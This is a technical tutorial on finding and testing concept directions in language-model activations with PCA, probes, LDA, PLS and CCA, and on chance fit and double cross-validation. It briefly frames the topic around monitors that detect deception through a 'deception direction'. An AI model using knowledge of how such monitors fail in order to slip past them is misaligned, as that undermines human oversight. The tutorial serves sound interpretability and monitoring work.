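# Concept directions in neural networks: how to test those found by PLS, CCA and other supervised projections

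## Activations, concept directions and supervised projections

A concept direction is a direction in a neural network's internal state along which some human concept, such as truthfulness, sentiment or a person's year of birth, appears to vary. Researchers fit these directions to labelled examples, then use them to read what a network represents about an input or to change the network's behaviour by shifting its internal state along the direction. In AI safety, the concepts include honesty and deception, and a monitor that relies on a "deception direction" is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the direction is related to deception. Several of the fitting methods are much older than today's networks. Partial least squares (PLS), for example, began in economics and spread to chemistry, where researchers have had four decades to learn how it fails.

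### Activations and labels

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Its length, d, depends on the network's design, and each activation can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A language model computes an activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher has to choose an input, a layer and a token.

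In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, for example, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Meta's language model Llama 2 for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people, with prompts such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" For each person, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name, in a layer about a third of the way through the network. For the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, stacking these activations gives a matrix X with n = 1,000 rows and d = 5,120 columns. The birth years form a list y, with one entry per row of X.

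The years in y were the model's own answers, right or wrong. A direction that predicts them is therefore a direction for the answer the model will give, rather than for the correct year. In other studies, y holds a yes/no label, such as whether a statement is true.

X and y are all that the methods below work from. What the later layers do with an activation never enters the calculation.

Researchers usually justify looking for concept directions with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong claim that networks represent every feature they use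 this way has known counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weaker claim that they represent some features this way is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. In one example they recount, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Linear classifiers on a small model trained on games of Othello told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours".

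### Six ways to pick a direction

We subtract the average from every column of X and from y. A direction w is a list of d weights, scaled to length one where the formula requires it. The product Xw contains a score for each of the n examples, which is the example's position along the direction. The methods differ in the criterion they apply to these scores when choosing w.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** uses no labels and picks the direction along which the scores spread out most:

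w = argmax Var(Xw), with ‖w‖ = 1

**Difference of means** draws an arrow from the average activation of one class to the average of the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The subtraction needs no optimisation. On matched pairs of examples, it also cancels whatever the two members of a pair share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

**A linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activation, with weights that make its errors on the training examples small:

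(w, b) = argmin Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation for example i, b is an offset, and λ penalizes large weights. Logistic regression is the common choice for yes/no labels.

**Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** picks the direction that puts the class averages far apart relative to the spread inside each class:

w = argmax (w·(μ₁ − μ₀))² / (wᵀSw), solved by w ∝ S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

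S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together among examples with the same label.

**PLS** picks the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the labels:

w = argmax Cov(Xw, y), with ‖w‖ = 1, solved by w ∝ Xᵀy

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** replaces covariance with correlation, and allows a whole second table Y (several labels, or the activations of another network) in place of the single list y:

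(w, v) = argmax Corr(Xw, Yv)

PLS maximizes the covariance between a direction's scores and the labels y, which depends on how widely the scores vary as well as how closely they track y. CCA maximizes correlation, which depends only on the tracking, so it can choose a direction in which the activations barely vary if that small variation lines up with y. This makes CCA more likely to overfit when there are few examples.

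PLS and CCA can both return more than one direction. After finding the first direction, PLS subtracts from X and y everything that the first scores account for, then repeats the search on what remains. Each direction found this way is called a component. In the birth-year study, seven PLS components accounted for 91% of the variance in the model's answers. A regression on PCA components, which are chosen without using the labels, found no similarly small predictive set. Mevik, Wehrens and Liland write in *Introduction to the pls Package*, a guide to a standard PLS software package, that the two approaches predict about equally well in most practical situations, and that PLS differs only in needing fewer components.

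With a single yes/no label, some of the six methods give the same direction. The first PLS component is exactly the difference of means, up to length. CCA gives the same direction as LDA, and so does a probe fitted by least squares without a penalty. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats LDA and the difference of means as two ends of one family, with a single regularisation setting that moves between them. Adding PLS components also moves from the difference of means towards LDA, because PLS regression converges on ordinary least squares as components are added, as *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) explains.

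When d exceeds n, the covariance matrices that LDA and CCA need to invert have no inverse, so both methods need regularisation to give a definite answer. PLS does not invert these matrices, which is much of its appeal for wide data.

### One data set, four directions

Take a network with only two neurons at the layer of interest and eight statements, four true and four false. The activations are:

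- true: (5, 3), (−1, −3), (3, −1), (1, 1)
- false: (1, 3), (−5, −3), (−1, −1), (−3, 1)

The averages are (2, 0) for the true statements and (−2, 0) for the false ones. Within each class, the points scatter mostly along the diagonal, where both neurons rise together. We code true as +1 and false as −1, and predict that a statement is true when its score is above zero.

| Method | Direction | Variance of scores | Covariance with label | Correlation with label | Correct out of 8 |
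|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | (0.85, 0.53) | 11.5 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Difference of means; first PLS component | (1, 0) | 9.0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Logistic probe, penalty near zero | (0.89, −0.45) | 5.0 | 1.79 | 0.80 | 8 |
| LDA; CCA | (0.78, −0.62) | 3.5 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 8 |

Each method does best on the criterion it maximizes, so the PCA direction has the largest variance, the PLS direction the largest covariance and the CCA direction the largest correlation. The PCA and CCA directions are about 70 degrees apart. The logistic probe gives a fourth direction. Because a line can separate these classes perfectly, the probe's direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between them as its penalty shrinks to zero.

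The difference of means and LDA disagree because LDA also accounts for variation unrelated to the concept. Suppose that making a false statement true shifts its activation by (4, 0), and that something unrelated to truth, such as sentence length, moves activations along the diagonal. The difference of means recovers the truth shift. LDA tilts away from it to cancel the diagonal scatter. Its score is proportional to 5a − 4b for an activation (a, b), so the truth shift changes that quantity by 20, while a diagonal move of (3, 3) changes it by only 3. The LDA direction is therefore better for telling true statements from false ones, but it describes the effect of truth on the activation less accurately.

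Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark pointed out in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a logistic regression probe can miss the truth direction if a second feature lies along a direction that is not perpendicular to it, even when the two features are statistically independent. They reported that difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic ones and had more influence on the model's output. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between the direction in which a concept moves activations and the perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the classes. Which of these counts as the concept direction depends on what it will be used for.

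In real networks, the methods agree to varying degrees. Researchers usually measure agreement with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the eight-point example, the cosine between the difference of means and LDA is 0.78. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the difference of means with logistic regression on two language models. The average cosine across layers was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models settle conflicts between instructions, reports three methods that all separate the classes cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B but yield three different directions. Its plots take each method at a different layer,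 so some of that difference may come from the layers. A safe working assumption is that the methods agree when the classes are well separated, but their agreement needs to be checked when the classes are not.

### Chance fit and unused information

The direction may also be an artifact, which would be a worse problem than disagreement between methods. This can happen in two different ways.

PLS returns a direction even when the labels have nothing to do with the activations, because some direction always has the greatest covariance with the labels. It would still return one if the 1,000 birth years were replaced with random numbers. With 5,120 coordinates per person and only 1,000 people, an ordinary linear regression could even fit those random numbers exactly. This statistical fault is chance fit, and a direction found this way will fail on people whose data weren't used to fit it.

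The relation may also be real even though the model doesn't use it. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy. They built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so a model had no reason to learn the property for its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's activations. The statistics were sound, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that the model relies on the property. We call this fault of interpretation "unused information".

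A concept is *decodable* if a researcher can predict it from activations on examples not used for fitting. It is *used* if changing the activations along the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour in the way expected for that concept, through the model's ordinary computation. Lee and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between the formation of a representation and its use, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

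Chance fit and unused information each need their own check. Fresh data and shuffled labels expose chance fit, but they can't show whether the network uses the information. A birth-year direction could predict perfectly for a million new people even if no later layer used it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, whose paper is about making the statistical tests more powerful and less computationally demanding, say that passing one is evidence of prediction but does not establish that the direction is the concept's cause. Establishing that requires intervening on the activations and observing the output, as Heinzerling and Inui went on to do.

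### Why chemists met the problem first

Chemometrics is the statistics of chemical measurement, and mostly concerns many measurements taken at once. Brereton notes in *The evolution of chemometrics* that some people date the field to the 1970s, when the Swedish chemist Svante Wold used the Swedish form of the word in a grant application. Like the birth-year study, a typical problem in chemometrics has many columns and few rows. An instrument can shine near-infrared light on a sample and quickly record the absorption at hundreds of wavelengths, but the label, such as the octane number of a gasoline, requires a separate measurement. The example datasets in Mevik and colleagues' software include 60 gasoline samples measured at 401 wavelengths and 28 yarns at 268. The gasoline data have nearly seven columns per row, compared with about five in the Llama 2 data.

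Chemists adopted PLS because it works on such tables, where ordinary regression fails. *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression* (Wold, Ruhe and colleagues, 1984) presented the method for regression and already used cross-validation to decide when to stop adding components. Cross-validation predicts each group of samples from a model fitted to the others. By then, drug designers had begun running their regressions on random numbers to see how often a good fit arose by chance. *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships* is an early example, and *The Probability of Chance Correlation Using Partial Least Squares (PLS)* (1993) later did the same for PLS. In 2013, Brereton was still complaining that PLS easily separates groups in random data, and that authors and referees prefer plots that show clear separation.

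### The order of the checks

How much evidence a good fit provides depends on how easily PLS and CCA fit meaningless labels, so it helps to establish that first. The statistical checks come next, followed by the causal ones, because we learn nothing about the concept by intervening on a direction that only reflects noise.

1. Measure prediction on examples that played no part in the fit or in the choice of the number of components.
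2. Shuffle the labels, rerun the whole analysis many times, and see how often chance does as well.
3. Repeat the analysis on untrained networks and on the raw input, to find out whether training had anything to do with the result.
4. Work out which neurons matter to the direction, and whether the answer is stable.
5. Look for other directions that predict equally well, and for other names that would fit this one.
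6. Remove the direction, replace its value or add to it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the concept predicts.

A claim that a model's activations reveal deception, or that a monitor will catch it, leans on all six.

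## How PLS and CCA fit meaningless labels

Suppose a researcher records activations for 200 statements and labels each one true or false by tossing a coin. Simple formulas predict the average in-sample fit of PLS and CCA to these labels, meaning the fit to the same examples used to find the direction. The formulas depend only on n, d and, for PLS, a measure of how unevenly the activations spread across directions.

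### One PLS component

The first PLS component has weights proportional to Xᵀy, so its scores are proportional to XXᵀy. The entry of XXᵀ for examples i and j is the dot product of their activations, which makes the score of example i a sum over all the examples:

tᵢ = (xᵢ·xᵢ)yᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)yⱼ

The first term is the example's own label times the squared length of its activation, so it always has the same sign as the label. The remaining terms contain the other examples' labels, which act as noise.

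Now let the activations be noise too, with d independent coordinates of variance 1. The squared length is then about d. A dot product between two different examples is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so n of them add up to about √(nd). The correlation between scores and labels comes out at

r ≈ d / √(d² + nd) = 1 / √(1 + n/d)

With n = 200 and d = 4,096, a common width for a language model's layers, r is about 0.98, even though the true correlation is zero. Each label contributes to its own example's score, and this contribution is large because the activation vectors are long. A new example wasn't used to compute the weights, so its score lacks the first term and the correlation disappears.

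Further components make the fit closer. For independent noise, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large noise matrices, leads to a formula for the share of label variance that m components account for:

R² ≈ 1 − 1 / (1 + d/n + (d/n)² + … + (d/n)ᵐ)

On independent noise with the same shape as the birth-year data, one component would explain 84% of the variance in random years, and two would explain 97%. The study's 91% would therefore be no evidence if it were an in-sample figure and the activations behaved like noise. Real activations are far from independent noise, though, so this doesn't show that the 91% is a fluke.

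### Correlated neurons

In real networks, neurons rise and fall together, and a few directions hold much of the variance. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations. The average squared length of an activation is then tr(C), the sum of the variances, and the dot product of two unrelated activations has variance tr(C²). Putting these into the same calculation replaces d with an effective dimension:

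d_eff = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

If 20 directions share the variance equally, d_eff is 20. If one direction holds nearly all of it, d_eff is close to 1, and the formula for r gives only a rough estimate because the result depends heavily on how the labels happen to fall along that direction.

| Effective dimension | Chance correlation, n = 200 | Chance correlation, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
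| 100 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

An effective dimension of 20 therefore lowers the chance correlation for 200 examples from 0.98 to 0.30. However, C is the covariance over all the inputs that the researcher could have sampled, so estimating d_eff from the 200 examples themselves can be misleading. Such an estimate cannot exceed 199, and for independent noise with d = 4,096 it would be about 191. Putting 191 into the formula gives a chance correlation of 0.70, which is much too low. When the covariance is estimated from the same examples, the correct formula is √(d_eff/n), which gives 0.98 again.

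The protection also weakens as components are added. If only 20 directions vary at all, the average R² can't exceed 20/199, a correlation of about 0.32, however many components are used. But if the other 4,076 directions vary even slightly, later components will use them, and the fit to random labels will climb towards 1.

The closest published result concerns degrees of freedom, which measure how much the fitted values change when the labels change. Ordinary regression uses one degree of freedom per coefficient. Krämer and Sugiyama (2010), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, proved that a single PLS component uses at least 1 + tr(S)/λ_max, where S is the sample correlation matrix of the variables and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. The bound holds if λ_max is at most half of tr(S). Counting components would give only 2, one for the component and one for the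 intercept. On a set of ozone measurements with 12 variables, every PLS model used at least 4 degrees of freedom, and models with three or more components used over 10. Regression on PCA components needed more components than PLS but fewer degrees of freedom. PLS needs few components partly because the labels help to choose each one, so counting components understates its degrees of freedom.

### CCA and least squares

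With a single list of labels, CCA is equivalent to unpenalized least squares, so its fit to meaningless labels can be explained geometrically. The labels y form a vector in a space with one dimension for each of the n examples. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, leaving n − 1. The d columns of X span a subspace, and R² is the share of the vector's squared length that lies within it.

Once d reaches n − 1, the surface fills the whole space (unless some columns duplicate others), and CCA reports a correlation of exactly 1 with any labels whatsoever. Below that point, a random arrow spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over n − 1 perpendicular directions, and d of these lie in the surface:

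average R² = d / (n − 1)

Researchers often reduce activations to their leading principal components before using CCA. With 50 components and 200 examples, coin-toss labels give an average R² of 50/199, or 0.25, which is a correlation of 0.50. A least-squares probe would label about 72% of the training examples correctly. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024), a review of the mathematics, gives the whole distribution for Gaussian data. With one label, R² follows a Beta distribution, and in this example it falls between about 0.17 and 0.34 in 95% of cases.

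Effective dimension doesn't help here, because in CCA d is 50 for 50 principal components, even if the first five hold nearly all the variance. The average of d/(n − 1) is exact for randomly ordered labels, whatever the activations look like.

CCA finds even stronger chance correlations when the second table is also wide, because it can then search for directions in both tables. The distribution in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review implies that two unrelated tables of 50 columns each, with 200 examples, have a largest canonical correlation of about 0.85. If the two tables together have more than n − 1 columns for n examples, at least one canonical correlation is exactly 1.

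### When a probe can separate any labelling

A linear probe for a yes/no label only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, which is easier than fitting the label values exactly. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a linear boundary can produce. His count assumes the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

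Let L(n, d) be the number of labellings of n points in d dimensions that a linear boundary can produce, and add one more point. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so L(n, d − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

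L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1)

and the solution is

L(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 14. For the corners of a square, the two missing ones give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

Dividing L by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a probe can fit coin-toss labels perfectly. It reaches 1 when d is n − 1, just as for CCA, but it is already one half when n is 2(d + 1). With 200 examples, it rises abruptly from about 0.4% at 80 dimensions to 50% at 99 and 99.9% at 120. With 4,096 neurons and 200 statements, a perfect fit is certain to exist whatever the labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the probe has found anything related to truth. A strong penalty on the weights can stop a probe from reaching the perfect fit,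 but the fit still exists.

### Random labels on real and simulated data

Chemists usually see chance fit in a score plot, which shows each sample's scores on the first two components, coloured by class. When y is a class label, they call the method PLS discriminant analysis, or PLS-DA. Researchers in metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things, have demonstrated the problem with a table of random numbers, 40 rows by 100 columns, whose rows they split into two arbitrary classes. PLS-DA almost always separates the two classes perfectly in the score plot. This happens because, by the formulas above, the scores on one component have a correlation of about 0.85 with random labels on noise of this shape, and two components together reach 0.95.

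They got the same result with real measurements. They took urine spectra with 382 channels from 23 healthy volunteers and divided the volunteers arbitrarily into groups of 11 and 12. The score plot showed the groups clearly separated. They then tested the model with Q2, which is one minus the squared prediction error on held-out examples divided by the squared spread of the labels. Q2 is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for one that always predicts the average. Their model had a Q2 of −0.18, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

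In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments on randomly labelled random points, ranging from two samples per feature to 200 features per sample. PLS-DA readily separated the classes once there were at least two features per sample, but the first component's cross-validated error rates in the four experiments were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, about what guessing achieves. A blog post, *Random Forest vs PLS on Random Data*, shows the same contrast with 100 samples and 1,000 features.

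Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, propose replacing the usual score plot with a cross-validated one, in which each sample's score comes from a model fitted without that sample. This keeps a sample's label from affecting its own score. But the points then come from several models with slightly different directions, so their positions are not strictly comparable. An ordinary score plot is still valid for looking for subgroups within a class, because fitting the labels does not push members of the same class apart.

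### When the signal is real but the direction is wrong

Coin-toss labels are the extreme case. A concept can also have a real direction in the activations while the fitted direction points mostly elsewhere.

With one yes/no label, the first PLS component is the difference of means, whose error is easy to calculate. Suppose the true averages are a distance D apart, the classes are of equal size, and each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The cosine between the fitted and true directions is then about

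1 / √(1 + 4dσ² / (nD²))

If D = 4σ, the signal is strong, and the true direction would classify 98% of new examples correctly. With n = 200 and d = 4,096, the fitted direction has a cosine of only 0.40 with the true one and classifies 79% of new examples correctly. A researcher who tests it on fresh data would rightly conclude that the concept is decodable. But about five-sixths of the direction's squared length is noise, which matters for interpreting its weights or steering with it.

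When Y is also a wide table, such as the activations of a second network, the alignment between the PLS directions and the true ones can fall to zero. Mergny and Zdeborová (2025), in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, analysed two large noisy tables, each containing one hidden pattern, where the two patterns have correlation ρ across examples. They found a sharp threshold below which the alignment tends to zero as the tables grow.

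The threshold is simplest when both tables have as many columns as rows. Let the noise in every entry have variance 1, and define a pattern's strength as its total squared size divided by the number of columns. PCA on a single table finds a pattern once its strength exceeds 1. Two patterns of strength 0.8 are therefore too weak for PCA, but PLS finds both if they are perfectly correlated. PCA can find two patterns of strength 1.5, but by Mergny and Zdeborová's formula PLS misses both unless their correlation ρ is above about 0.19. CCA does no better, since Mergny and Zdeborová proved that PLS succeeds wherever CCA does in this model.

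Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, independently reached the same threshold but concluded, more favourably, that PLS detects shared patterns whenever separate PCAs do. The example with strength 1.5 contradicts this for weakly correlated patterns, so their conclusion can only hold when the shared patterns are strongly correlated. A researcher who doesn't know how strongly two tables are related should also run PCA on each.

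Léger and Chatelain also found that the leading PLS components may have nothing to do with what the tables share. In one simulation, they built two tables with no common pattern. Each had 8,000 rows, with 800 columns in one table and 4,000 in the other. Each table had two strong patterns of its own, and all four showed up as leading PLS components. For the strongest pattern in the narrower table, their formula gives a cosine of 0.92 between the fitted direction and the pattern. The paired direction in the other table did not match any pattern there.

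Among thousands of columns, some combination always correlates modestly with any given pattern by chance. If the pattern has very large variance, the resulting covariance can exceed that of a real relation between patterns with less variance, and PLS then picks the chance correlation. In a language model, the high-variance pattern might be the length or topic of the text. According to the theory, one partly shared pattern can also appear as two components, and noise skews the fitted directions even when the signal is well above the threshold.

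Both papers assume that the number of columns in each table grows in proportion to the number of examples. Léger and Chatelain point out that PLS with a single label does not meet this assumption. In that case, the cosine formula above applies, and the alignment declines gradually.

### How many examples stable weights need

Neuroscientists use CCA and PLS to relate brain scans to behaviour. To measure how many people this takes, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, generated artificial data with a known relation between two tables and checked how well each method recovered it. They considered a sample large enough if it gave a 90% chance of detecting the relation and at most 10% error in its strength, weights, scores and loadings (the correlations between scores and original variables). For the weights,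 this means a cosine of at least 0.9 with the true direction.

At a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features in both tables, and PLS needed more. A typical brain-behaviour study has about 5. Helmer and colleagues then collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications and found that the number of samples per feature alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations. The studies covered many different kinds of scan and behaviour, so much of the reported strength of these relations probably reflected the number of samples per feature.

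Real data showed the same pattern. The team reduced scans and behavioural measures to 100 principal components each, then compared the CCA weights from separate groups of people. The weights barely resembled each other with the roughly 1,000 participants of the Human Connectome Project, but were nearly identical with 20,000 participants from the UK Biobank.

At 50 samples per feature, a layer of 4,096 neurons and one label would need about 200,000 examples, while 50 principal components and one label would need about 2,550. These figures are rough because the simulations used far fewer features than a language model has neurons. Many concepts also correlate with activations much more strongly than 0.3, and the number of examples needed drops quickly as the true correlation rises.

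PLS weights can look stable when they are wrong. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations, PLS weights from separate small samples often resembled each other but differed greatly from the true weights, and they leaned towards the first principal component. This happens because PLS computes the weights as Xᵀy. With random labels, that is a sum of activations with random signs, which mostly points along the directions in which the activations vary most. If the activations have an effective dimension of 20, the cosine between two PLS directions fitted to separate sets of coin-toss labels typically has an absolute value of about 0.22, compared with 0.016 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A researcher who used 0.016 as the baseline would wrongly conclude from a cosine of 0.22 that the direction had replicated.

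A large sample does not guarantee stability either. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* found, in data from more than 9,000 children, that the leading component relating brain structure to a checklist of behavioural problems was statistically significant under both CCA and PLS but not consistently stable or reproducible. The component for cognitive test scores was stable and reproducible.

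### CCA between two layers

Researchers also use CCA without labels, to measure how similarly two layers or two networks represent inputs. They record both sets of activations for the same n inputs, run CCA between them and average the canonical correlations. CCA is useful here because its result stays the same after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, and a network's next layer could undo such a transformation by adjusting its weights.

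The same property makes the comparison useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as recorded inputs and its activations are linearly independent, an invertible transformation can turn them into any other linearly independent set. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that every similarity measure with this invariance gives the same result for all such layers. For CCA the result is a perfect correlation, even between layers with nothing in common. The direct remedy is to record more inputs than there are neurons, but the paper notes that some layers have more neurons than the network's training set has examples.

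Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to the principal components that hold a fixed share of its variance. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) explains that this step breaks the full invariance, because a linear transformation can change which components survive. The theorem then no longer strictly applies, but unrelated layers can still correlate strongly by chance. If two unrelated layers are each reduced to 100 components and n is 200, the average squared canonical correlation is 100/199, or about 0.50. If each is reduced to 150, at least 101 of the correlations are exactly 1.

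Kornblith and colleagues recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but not under other linear transformations, so directions with more variance affect it more. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while the CCA-based measures failed to do so.

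CKA also has a chance level. Its expected value for two unrelated layers with the same effective dimension d_eff is about 1/(1 + n/d_eff), the square of the chance correlation derived above for one PLS component. With n = 200 inputs, this is 0.09 at an effective dimension of 20 but 0.95 for independent noise in 4,096 neurons. The quantity in CKA's numerator has an unbiased estimator, and using it throughout the formula removes most of this inflation.

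## Splitting the data and choosing the number of components

Cross-validation scores each example using a model fitted without that example's label, which is enough if the researcher fixed everything else in advance. Usually, though, the researcher also uses the held-out errors to choose the number of components, the layer or the penalty, so the held-out labels still influence the result.

### Q2 on eight statements

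Written out, Q2 is:

Q2 = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i from a model fitted without it, and ȳ is the average label.

We can illustrate the calculation with the eight statements from the two-neuron example. They form four pairs, such as (5, 3) and (1, 3), in which the true statement's activation differs from the false one's by (4, 0). We hold out one pair at a time, fit PLS to the other six statements and predict the labels of the held-out pair.

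Holding out the pair (5, 3) and (1, 3) leaves six statements with an average activation of (−1, −1). Their class averages differ by (4, 0), so the first PLS component is the first neuron. Regressing the labels on that neuron gives a slope of 0.3. The held-out true statement is 6 above the training average on this neuron and the false one is 2 above, so the predictions are 1.8 and 0.6.

| Held-out statement | Label | Prediction, 1 component | Squared error | Prediction, 2 components | Squared error |
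|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | +1 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 0.60 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (−1, −3) | +1 | −0.60 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (−5, −3) | −1 | −1.80 | 0.64 | −1.33 | 0.11 |
| (3, −1) | +1 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0.78 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.53 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0.13 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 1.53 |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | −0.65 | 0.12 | −1.88 | 0.78 |

The squared errors add up to 8.15 with one component and 6.83 with two, and the total sum of squares of the labels is 8. Q2 is therefore −0.02 with one component and 0.15 with two. The in-sample R² values are much higher, at 0.44 and 0.69.

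Counting correct labels reverses the ranking. One component classifies six of the eight statements correctly, while two components classify only four correctly and put two more exactly on the boundary. The choice of measure can therefore change how many components we select. *Double-check* (2012) compared several measures on three metabolomics data sets, including Q2 and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Q2 tended to select fewer components than the AUROC or the number of errors (the opposite of what happens with our eight statements), and was worse at detecting small differences between two groups. The AUROC or the number of errors is the better choice for a yes/no concept, while Q2 suits numerical labels such as birth years.

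### Double cross-validation, step by step

In double cross-validation, an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the error. With five folds in each loop, the procedure is:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining examples into five inner folds. For every candidate setting, fit the model to four inner folds, predict the fifth, and repeat until every inner fold has had its turn.
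4. Choose a setting from these inner errors.
5. Refit the model with that setting to all the examples outside the outer fold, and predict the outer fold once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and compute Q2 or the AUROC from the outer predictions only.

The examples used to measure the error must play no part in fitting or selecting the model, as Baumann and Baumann (2014) state in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*. (QSAR models predict a molecule's properties from its structure.) Medical researchers currently use the five-by-five version. *Serum metabolomics identifies unique inflammatory signatures to distinguish rheumatoid arthritis responders*, for example, uses it to choose the number of PLS components for distinguishing groups of patients.

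Every step that learns from the data belongs inside the cross-validation loops. Lee, Liong and Jemain (2018), in *Partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) for classification of high-dimensional (HD) data*, reviewed 68 articles and warned that even the averages and standard deviations used to centre and scale the columns should come from the training examples alone, a precaution they say most researchers skip. Centring on all the data usually does little harm because it ignores the labels, but using all the labels to select neurons greatly inflates the held-out accuracy. Suppose a researcher has 200 examples with coin-toss labels and 4,096 independent neurons, keeps the 50 neurons that correlate best with the labels across all 200 examples, and then cross-validates a difference of means. The held-out accuracy will be almost 90%.

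Double cross-validation with five outer folds measures how well the whole procedure predicts, but it produces five slightly different directions, and a monitor needs only one. Researchers usually run the inner loop once more on all the examples, fit the final direction with the setting it selects, and report the outer-loop error as the estimate of that direction's performance.

The five directions can agree without being right, because any two of the outer training sets share three-quarters of their examples. On independent noise with coin-toss labels, this overlap alone gives two difference-of-means directions a cosine of about 0.75.

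### Where the missing errors go

The metabolomics researchers who found a clear separation between arbitrary groups of 23 volunteers also measured how much each of three validation procedures underestimates error. The task was to predict sex from the urine spectra of the 11 men and 12 women. The researchers shuffled the labels 2,000 times and counted the errors under each procedure. Shuffled labels carry no information, so an unbiased procedure should average 11.5 errors out of 23.

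| Procedure | Average errors out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Refitting: choose the number of components by cross-validation, then fit and predict all 23 | 1.5 |
| Single cross-validation: use the same held-out predictions to choose the number and report the error | 10.0 |
| Double cross-validation | 11.5 |

Refitting badly undercounts errors even though cross-validation chose the number of components, because every volunteer's label helped to set the weights. Single cross-validation fixes the problem with the weights, but its error count is still 1.5 too low.

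Single cross-validation undercounts errors because the researcher picks the best result for each shuffle. For any fixed number of components, the held-out predictions are wrong 11.5 times on average. But for one particular shuffle, the count might be 13 with one component, 10 with two and 12 with three, and the researcher reports the 10. A different number of components may do best on the next shuffle, but the researcher again reports the lowest count, so the average reported count must be below 11.5.

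The size of the gap is also plausible. If the errors were independent coin tosses, the error count would have a standard deviation of 2.4, and the better of two independent attempts would average about 10.1 errors. Choosing the number of components therefore lowered the error count by roughly as much as one extra attempt at guessing would. In double cross-validation, the choice benefits from chance just as much, but that benefit does not carry over to the outer fold. With the true labels, the team's double cross-validation made 3.35 errors on average, so the spectra did contain information about sex.

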